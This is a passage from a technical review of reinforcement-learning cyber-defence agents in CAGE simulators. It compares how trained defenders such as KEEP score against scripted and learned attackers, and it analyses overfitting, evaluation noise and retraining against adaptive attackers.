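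Rice and colleagues ran the stock script and Wrecker against the released versions of two defenders for 100 episodes each. KEEP, the graph-based defender, scored −187.32 against the stock script and −1,115.65 against Wrecker. H-MARL Expert, the hierarchical defender with a hand-written master rule, scored −136.43 against the stock script and −842.76 against Wrecker. Both defenders lost about six times as much to Wrecker.

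### Which change does the damage

Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against five versions intermediate between the two scripts. All five use Wrecker's action probabilities. One picks hosts at random, as the stock script does, and the others put different amounts of weight on hosts with root access.

| Action probabilities | Weight on hosts with root access | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Random choice | −187.32 |
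| Wrecker's | Random choice | −316.62 |
| Wrecker's | 4% | −325.11 |
| Wrecker's | 16% | −539.17 |
| Wrecker's | 32% | −773.08 |
| Wrecker's | 48% | −928.16 |
| Wrecker's | 64% (Wrecker itself) | −1,115.65 |

The new probabilities account for 129 of the 928 points of added loss, or 14%. The other 799 points appear as the attacker returns increasingly often to machines it already holds. Nobody tested the preference for held hosts with the stock probabilities, so the split could differ if the changes were made in the other order. The preference would probably still account for most of the added loss, because the stock script already uses all its actions for disruption once it has root access and has scanned the subnet.

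The variants of the stock script that Singh and colleagues tried did not change how often the attacker returned to a captured machine, which may be why they did so little harm. The most damaging variant always chose Impact over Degrade. The defender loses 10 points for an Impact in two of the mission's three phases, and between 1 and 3 points when a user fails to reach a degraded service. Expert still scored −173.17 against this variant, only 44 points below its score against the stock script.

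### Wrecker and the learned attackers

Comparing Wrecker with Trident requires both studies to have attacked the same trained defenders. They very probably did for Expert, since Masukawa and colleagues report using the official weights, and Rice and colleagues found that the 16 files in Trident's repository are identical to the released ones. Expert scored −849.85 against Trident and −842.76 against Wrecker. Six evaluations against Wrecker ranged from −842.76 to −915.97, so the two attackers are about equally damaging to this defender.

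The graph-based defender scored −2,083.68 against Trident and −1,115.65 against Wrecker. Trident therefore looks far stronger, but the gap of 968 points may come from the defender as well as the attacker, because Masukawa and colleagues retrained the defender while Rice and colleagues used the released version. The retrained copy scored −202.34 against the stock script, within the range Rice and colleagues measured for the released version (−202.61 to −180.07), but two defenders can match on the stock script and still differ against a harsher attacker. Trident also trained a separate attacker for each defender, whereas Wrecker is one script for both.

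Rice and colleagues wrote Wrecker in the format that Trident uses for its attackers. It did much more damage than the attackers that Masukawa and colleagues trained with PPO, against which Expert scored −271.88 and the retrained graph-based defender scored −311.11. An attacker can therefore expose a large weakness without being trained, but such scripts aren't easy to invent. Most of the older hand-written scripts that Rice and colleagues tried did less damage to KEEP than the stock one.

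### An overfitted defender or a stronger attacker

A fall in score combines two effects. Let L(d, a) be the loss of defender d to attacker a. Let s be the script used in training and w the new attacker, and let d_s and d_w be defenders trained against each. Then

L(d_s, w) − L(d_s, s) = [L(d_w, w) − L(d_s, s)] + [L(d_s, w) − L(d_w, w)]

The first bracket is the extra loss that a defender suffers even when trained against the new attacker, so it reflects the attacker's strength. The second is the additional loss from having trained against a different attacker, which is the part that overfitting explains.

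The MiniCAGE experiment by McFadden and colleagues provides the three scores needed to separate overfitting from the attacker's strength. A defender trained against B_line lost 19.0 points to B_line and 104.1 to Meander, a difference of 85.1. A defender trained against Meander lost 61.0 to Meander. Of the 85.1 points, 42.0 are therefore due to Meander's greater strength and 43.1 to training against the wrong script. A better-trained Meander specialist would increase the share due to overfitting, but the full 85.1 points clearly overstate overfitting here.

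For KEEP and Wrecker, L(d_w, w) is unknown because nobody has trained a defender from scratch against Wrecker. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against it in three runs with different random seeds. The scores, averaged over three evaluations per run, improved by 26, 72 and 109 points, a small part of the 928 lost. In three similar runs against the version with 32% weight, two of the defenders got worse against the attacker they had just trained on. These six runs are only weak evidence that a much better defence doesn't exist, because they started from a finished policy and KEEP's released training code discards four-fifths of the episodes it generates.

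A hand-written defender that can see which machines the attacker actually holds gives a rough idea of what is possible. It restores each compromised machine it is responsible for, at most once every 30 steps, and scored −274.88 against Wrecker. It sent about 74 Restore commands per episode, almost exactly as many as KEEP, so KEEP's problem is largely where and when it restores. If a defender trained against Wrecker could match this rule, overfitting would account for 841 of the 928 points. If it could do no better than the best continued run, overfitting would account for about 109. On this evidence, the true figure could be almost anywhere between the two, because a real defender has to work from incomplete alerts.

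Rice and colleagues also added a supervisor to the trained defenders, a simple rule with access to the true state. It orders a Restore when the attacker holds a machine, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent.

| Defender | Wrecker, alone | Wrecker, supervised | Share of added loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −1,115.65 | −490.72 | 67.3% |
| H-MARL Expert | −842.76 | −427.96 | 58.7% |

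Against the stock script, the same supervisor improved KEEP's score by only 12.5 points and Expert's by 3.3, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The defenders could thus have avoided most of the loss to Wrecker with their existing powers and better knowledge of where the attacker was. This is evidence that Wrecker would not overwhelm every defence. It doesn't establish overfitting, because the supervisor has information that KEEP could not get from any amount of training.

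Two more versions of the supervisor, each able to send up to 77 orders per episode, suggest how much that information matters. With access to the true state, the supervisor raised KEEP's score against Wrecker to −874.27. With only the alerts that KEEP's own agents had received, the score was −1,080.73, a gain of 35 points that could easily be noise. The alerts were a poor guide to where the attacker was, since it was present on flagged machines only 28% of the time, compared with 20% across all the machines the agents defended. A trained defender might extract more from the same alerts than the supervisor's rule did.

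In the alert-based runs, Wrecker held about 20% of the defended machines at any one time, against 21% for the stock script, yet the loss was four times as large (1,080.73 compared with 262.71). The greater loss per captured machine may reflect both a stronger attacker and the way KEEP was trained. The stock script seldom returns to exploit its foothold, so a defender trained against it has little reason to hunt for a quiet intruder. KEEP may have learned to tolerate intrusions that did little damage only because of how the script behaves.

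Singh and colleagues found some evidence that their defender's search for intruders became specialised. The part that investigates machines learned a different strategy for each script, although brief further training was enough to adapt it. They could reuse the part that cleans up infected machines with little change.

Separating the two effects would require training several defenders from scratch against Wrecker and testing each against both scripts. An untrained defender's score against Wrecker would also help, but Rice and colleagues report a do-nothing defender's score only against the stock script.

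### Commands that never ran

The supervisor's results depend on how the simulator handles commands sent to busy agents. Many CAGE 4 actions take several steps, and the simulator discards any command sent to an agent that is still busy, without reporting an error. It also deducts one point from the defenders for every Restore command, including discarded ones. The challenge's reward tables omit this penalty.

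At first, Rice and colleagues' supervisor sent its orders whether or not the agent was busy. Only 60.5% of them took effect on KEEP and 35.8% on Expert. It recovered 48.7% of the added loss for KEEP and 14.0% for Expert, so Expert's design seemed much harder to correct from outside. When the supervisor waited until each agent was free, the gap shrank to about nine percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

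Attackers can lose commands in the same way. The stock script and Wrecker both wait while an action is in progress. A learned attacker that does not wait could send commands throughout a four-step exploit and have them all ignored. Rice and colleagues did not measure how much this would weaken an attacker, but it is worth ruling out before treating a weak attack as proof of a strong defence.

### How noisy the scores are

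KEEP samples each action from a probability distribution. The official evaluation fixes the random seed for the network and its events but not for the defender's choices, so running the same test twice gives different scores.

Rice and colleagues repeated the 100 test episodes with four sets of random choices. Against the stock script, KEEP's score for the same starting episode had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The differences between episodes, after averaging out those choices, had a standard deviation of 21.03. The share of the variance due to KEEP's own sampling is

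59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 88.9%

The standard error of an average over 100 episodes is √[(59.39² + 21.03²) / 100], or about 6.3 points. Four evaluations of the same defender differed by as much as 14.9 points.

Small differences between CAGE 4 defenders' scores therefore mean little. The top two entries on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If both are as noisy as KEEP, the standard error of that difference is about 8.9 points, so the order could easily reverse. The 9.5-point gain that Palmer and colleagues found from reward shaping in CAGE 4 is close to that standard error. On the ladder of scripts, the 8.5-point gap between random host choice and 4% weight is also too small to interpret.

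The drop in scores against Wrecker is far larger than this noise. Scores vary more against Wrecker, with a standard error of 32.4 points, but KEEP's drop of 928 points is still about 28 times the standard error of the difference. The best of KEEP's repeated scores against Wrecker is 909 points below its worst against the stock script, and the same gap for Expert is 705 points.

The hidden penalty for Restore commands doesn't explain the collapse either. It makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss against the stock script but only 6.6% of its loss against Wrecker. Without the penalty, KEEP's loss against Wrecker would be about nine and a half times its loss against the stock script, instead of six times. The penalty matters more for ranking defenders, since it accounts for 40.3 points of the 50.89-point gap between KEEP and Expert against the stock script.

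A defender's score can also change when the attacker stays the same. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its score against the stock script dropped to −552.22. A researcher who compared that result with someone else's −187 could conclude that the defender had become three times worse, when only the evaluation setting differed. Scores also vary between training runs. After 2,000 updates with a repaired version of KEEP's training code, defenders from three random seeds averaged −189.97, −218.71 and −316.72.

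Published results seldom allow readers to check for these problems. Rice and colleagues checked whether five sets of CAGE 4 results reported the exact defender used, the sampling method and spread, the scoring rule and scenario, and the attacker. None reported all four. McFadden and colleagues found in their wider review that 44 of 66 papers did not adequately examine how results vary between training runs. They recommend at least five runs, and 20 or more for stronger claims.

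The sixfold loss is therefore solid evidence about two trained defenders, which researchers use because their code and weights are public. KEEP came fifth in the CAGE 4 competition, and King and colleagues describe it as the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. The four teams above it released neither code nor trained agents, so other researchers cannot run Wrecker against the defences that did best against the stock script.

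## Training defenders against learned attackers, 2024 to 2026

Rice and colleagues tried to repair KEEP by training it further against Wrecker, but it recovered only a small part of what it had lost. Wrecker is a script, and an attacker that learns may be better to train against. Hicks and colleagues advise developers to let attackers and defenders evolve together where feasible. Masukawa and colleagues had a suitable attacker, but they left co-evolution to future work and did not retrain any of the defenders that the attacker had beaten. Two smaller projects did train defenders against learned attackers.

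### Attackers with different goals

*Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) uses two attackers with the same actions but different rewards. The ransomware attacker has to control at least 80% of the network. The other represents an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled intruder with a specific target, and is rewarded only for taking data from one high-value machine.

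The experiments ran in Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator from the UK's ARCD programme. The defender can scan, patch, restore or isolate machines. Its alerts detect 60% of attacks and flag harmless activity 10% of the time. It earns 5,000 points for eliminating the attacker, minus penalties for its actions.

Attackers and defenders learned at the same time, under four training regimes:

- In two single-type regimes, the defender met only the ransomware attacker or only the APT attacker.
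- In the alternating regime, one defender network met either attacker, chosen at random each round.
- The hierarchical regime used the same random choice, but the defender had two lower-level policies and a manager network that periodically chose between them.

Every run lasted 3,500 rounds, so the alternating and hierarchical defenders had about half as much training against each attacker as a specialist had against its only attacker.

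Galinkin and colleagues tested the defenders on random networks of 50 machines. The hierarchical defender had the best average score across both attackers (383.28) and won 17.6% of its games, compared with 17.25% for the alternating defender. The APT specialist had the best average score against the APT attacker. The defenders still lost most games. The alternating defender had the highest win rate in any pairing, 31% against ransomware, and no defender won more than 4.6% of its games against the APT attacker.

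The ranking changes under the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores. The alternating defender then comes first with −326.01, ahead of the hierarchical one with −369.52. This measure suits the game badly because it discards every win if a defender wins less than a quarter of its games, since wins score at least 0 and defeats at most 0. Against the APT attacker, it therefore measures only how little the defender spent before losing.

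Galinkin and colleagues conclude that a defender trained on one attacker type can also work against the other, though with worse results. Their example is the APT specialist's performance against ransomware, but elsewhere they describe that performance as truly poor on the interquartile mean. The evidence for training on both types is stronger, because the two defenders trained that way beat both specialists on average.

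Galinkin and colleagues included no scripted attacker in their study, so it can't show whether training against learned attackers produces better defenders than training against scripted ones. During training, the defenders' rewards started high and fell towards zero as the attackers improved. The researchers did not freeze the defenders after training and train new attackers against them.

### New actions for the CAGE 2 attacker

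A defender may also meet techniques that did not exist when it trained. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, which Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos published in October 2026, added two actions to CAGE 2:

- Denial of service floods a machine's network services. The attacker cannot advance on that machine until it stops the flood, but the flood can disrupt services and distract the defender.
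- A stealthy exploit replaces the ordinary one. The defender's monitoring detects it 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit.

B_line has to break into four machines on its route to the operational server. If detections are independent, the probability that all four exploits go unnoticed is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, for stealthy exploits and 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million, for ordinary ones.

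Nobody had written a script that used the new actions well, so the three researchers trained attackers with PPO. The standard CAGE 2 reward gives an attacker little guidance on its way to the operational server. They therefore wrote a behaviour tree, a branching plan of subtasks that a program checks from the top at every step. This tree doesn't choose anyone's actions. It rewards the attacker for progress through four stages:

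1. Flood at least three machines, if denial of service is available.
2. Break into an enterprise server from a user machine.
3. Break into the operational server from there.
4. Keep disrupting the operational server.

The attacker's neural network also receives the current stage as input. Each attacker trained for 1.25 million steps against one frozen defender. The researchers ran the training four times and kept the most successful attacker.

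The defenders were the Cardiff agent and a CAGE 2 version of KEEP, the graph-based design by King and colleagues. Both had trained against the scripted attackers B_line and Meander, and neither script ever disrupted the operational server when facing them. The table shows the percentage of time steps in which the learned attackers disrupted it.

| Attacker's actions | Cardiff, standard reward | Cardiff, tree reward | KEEP, standard reward | KEEP, tree reward |
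|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| With denial of service | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| With stealthy exploit | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| With both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

In the first row, the Cardiff agent failed badly against an attacker that used a new strategy but had only the original actions. KEEP kept that attacker away from the operational server and failed only once the attacker had a new action.

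The attacker's reward made a large difference. With the standard reward, the attacker with the original actions succeeded against the Cardiff agent in only 3% of steps. Giving the attacker its current stage as an input mattered less. It sped up learning on average, but attackers without this input did about as well in the final tests.

Even the strongest attackers were not best responses. An attacker with both new actions could ignore denial of service and use only the stealthy exploit, so it should be able to disrupt KEEP's server at least 71% of the time. It did so only 63% of the time, perhaps because the tree required it to flood three machines first.

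### What KEEP gained and lost by adapting

Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos then froze the learned attackers and continued training KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker, B_line and Meander. They did this separately for each set of attacker actions. They did not retrain the Cardiff agent, the defender that had failed in all four settings, because its rule for choosing a specialist did not fit their training method.

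The table gives KEEP's average score over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Before adapting, KEEP scored −14.9 against B_line and −16.8 against Meander. These scores were the same in every setting because the two scripted attackers do not use the new actions.

| Attacker's actions | Learned attacker, before | Learned attacker, after | B_line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
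| With denial of service | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| With stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| With both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

In the three settings with new actions, adaptation removed more than 92% of the loss to the learned attacker. The attacker with the stealthy exploit still disrupted the server in 8% of steps, but the others no longer disrupted it.

All eight scores against the old scripts got worse, by 2 to 10 points. The researchers call this decline marginal, but KEEP's loss to B_line rose by two-thirds in the setting with the stealthy exploit. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often each attacker appears. In that setting, KEEP gained 702.3 points against the learned attacker and gave up an average of 7.45 against the two scripts. If f is the share of intrusions by the learned attacker and the scripts split the rest equally,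 adapting pays when

702.3f > 7.45(1 − f)

which means f has to be above about 1%. With the original actions, KEEP gained only 6.2 points against the learned attacker and lost 2.9 against B_line and 4.3 against Meander. If all three were equally common, the adapted defender would do slightly worse than the original.

Differences of a few points could also come from chance in training. When Rice and colleagues trained the CAGE 4 version of KEEP three times in the same way, the resulting defenders scored up to 126.7 points apart. CAGE 4 uses a different scoring scale, but this variation is still a reason to give little weight to the small losses against the scripted attackers. The gains of 371 to 854 points are much harder to attribute to chance.

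The repair worked far better than the attempt to retrain KEEP against Wrecker. CAGE 2 is a smaller game with a single defending agent and a fixed network, which may make adaptation easier. The learned attacker may also have been easier to counter, because it had specialised in beating one version of KEEP and did not change when KEEP did. McDonald's dedicated attacker had become predictable in the same way. No experiment has tested either explanation.

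Each adapted copy of KEEP also has scores only for the set of actions it trained on. The copy that learned to handle denial of service might still fail against the stealthy exploit, so the original problem with unfamiliar techniques could return when an attacker gains another new action. A version of B_line with the stealthy exploit would have been a useful test because it combines a familiar strategy with a new capability.

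### Recognising the attacker during play

A defender can keep several policies and work out which one it needs, rather than rely on one policy trained to handle every attacker. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) presents a behaviour tree with one defender policy specialised for B_line and another for Meander. The tree can switch between them during an episode.

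RedSwitch is a scripted attacker that starts as Meander and switches to B_line at a random point between steps 10 and 30. The Cardiff agent, which identifies its attacker at the start and keeps to that choice, scored −32.03 against it. The new defender, which uses a neural network to detect a switch from the last five observations, scored −19.56. A defender that received the attacker's identity directly from the simulator scored −17.84, so the learned detector achieved about 88% of the possible improvement over the Cardiff agent. However, the detector had trained on labelled examples of such switches, and the defender already had a specialist for each of the two scripts.

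*Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, from June 2026, extends this tree with a method for inferring the attacker's individual actions. The defender cannot see those actions, but it can see how the network changes. The method trains four neural networks in three stages:

1. One network reads two successive observations and the defender's action between them, and produces a short code for the attacker's hidden move. A second network has to predict the later observation from the earlier one, the defender's action and this code. Training them together pushes the first network to put useful information about the attacker into the code.
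2. A third network learns to reproduce the codes.
3. A fourth network translates each code into a type of action, a target machine and a subnet. It learns from the attacker's true actions, which the simulator can supply for training but a real network could not.

The researchers trained one set of networks on B_line and another on Meander, with 10,000 steps of data for each. They then tested the networks on RedSwitch without further training.

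| Attacker | Correct action and machine | Correct action and subnet |
|---|---|---|
| B_line | 95.28% | 99.82% |
| Meander | 77.71% | 97.49% |
| RedSwitch | 83.83% | 95.85% |

For the action and subnet, accuracy is lower against RedSwitch than against either script. For the action and machine, it falls between the two, but it should have been higher. If RedSwitch changes at step 20 on average, it spends 20% of a 100-step episode as Meander and 80% as B_line. Weighting the two scripts' results accordingly gives

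0.2 × 77.71% + 0.8 × 95.28% ≈ 91.8%

The actual result is 8 points lower. The researchers report that the switch leads the network into states absent from the training data, which would explain some of the shortfall. Even a new combination of two familiar attackers therefore makes the predictions less reliable.

If the defender has no model for its opponent, the tree runs a step called "PolicyNotFound!", which records what happened for later analysis. This is more sensible than forcing every attacker into a known category, the mistake that led the Cardiff agent to choose the wrong specialist against a slower Meander. But the record doesn't help the defender during that attack, and the researchers tested no attacker from outside the two known scripts. They also didn't use the predictions to train stronger defenders, which they leave to future work. Each set of networks is specific to one defender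 policy, so a developer who adapts the defender would probably have to retrain them.

### Training a new attacker after the repair

The adapted KEEP trained against all three attackers it has faced. Its scores show that it can learn to beat a particular learned attacker without forgetting much about the scripted ones. To find out whether it has become harder to exploit, a researcher would have to freeze it again and train a new attacker against it.

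Experiments with the board game Go show that results can be misleading without this step. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, until it won 92% of games. This extra training used 8% as much computing power as the defence had.

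They also alternated attack and defence training for nine rounds. With a moderate amount of search per move, each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. Yet the last attacker won up to 90% of its games against the final defender, depending on how much search the defender used. A separately trained attacker won 81% of its games against the final defender, after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train that defender. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which a human player can easily learn to avoid.

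In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker did poorly against the defender it was meant to beat. Tseng and colleagues think the attackers' training had stalled, because the last attacker beat all the defenders, including those three. A single failed attempt to retrain an attacker is therefore weak evidence that the defender has been fixed.

The percentages from Go don't apply to network defence, because both Go players see the whole board, while a network attacker must infer what the defender has done. But the same pattern has appeared in CAGE 2. The double-oracle method, which *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* also uses, repeats the retraining in every round. Even so, Palmer and colleagues found their most damaging attacker only after a longer training run.

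Continuing to train the attacker may also produce a better defender. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models became more robust when trained against attackers that kept learning than when trained against frozen ones.

Repeating the original attack experiment on the adapted KEEP would take four runs of 1.25 million steps in each setting. Some runs should start from the old attacker, which already knows how to reach the operational server, and others from a random network, as Palmer and colleagues' longer run did. At least one attacker should also be rewarded directly for the defender's losses. The behaviour tree rewards progress towards the operational server, but an attacker can do harm without getting there, for example by repeatedly forcing the defender to restore an enterprise server. The adapted KEEP lost 55.2 points to the stealthy attacker it trained on. If it lost little more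 than that to several of these new attackers, there would be much stronger evidence that the adaptation works against attackers in general. A loss near the original 757.5 points would mean that KEEP had learned to stop only the attacker it trained on.
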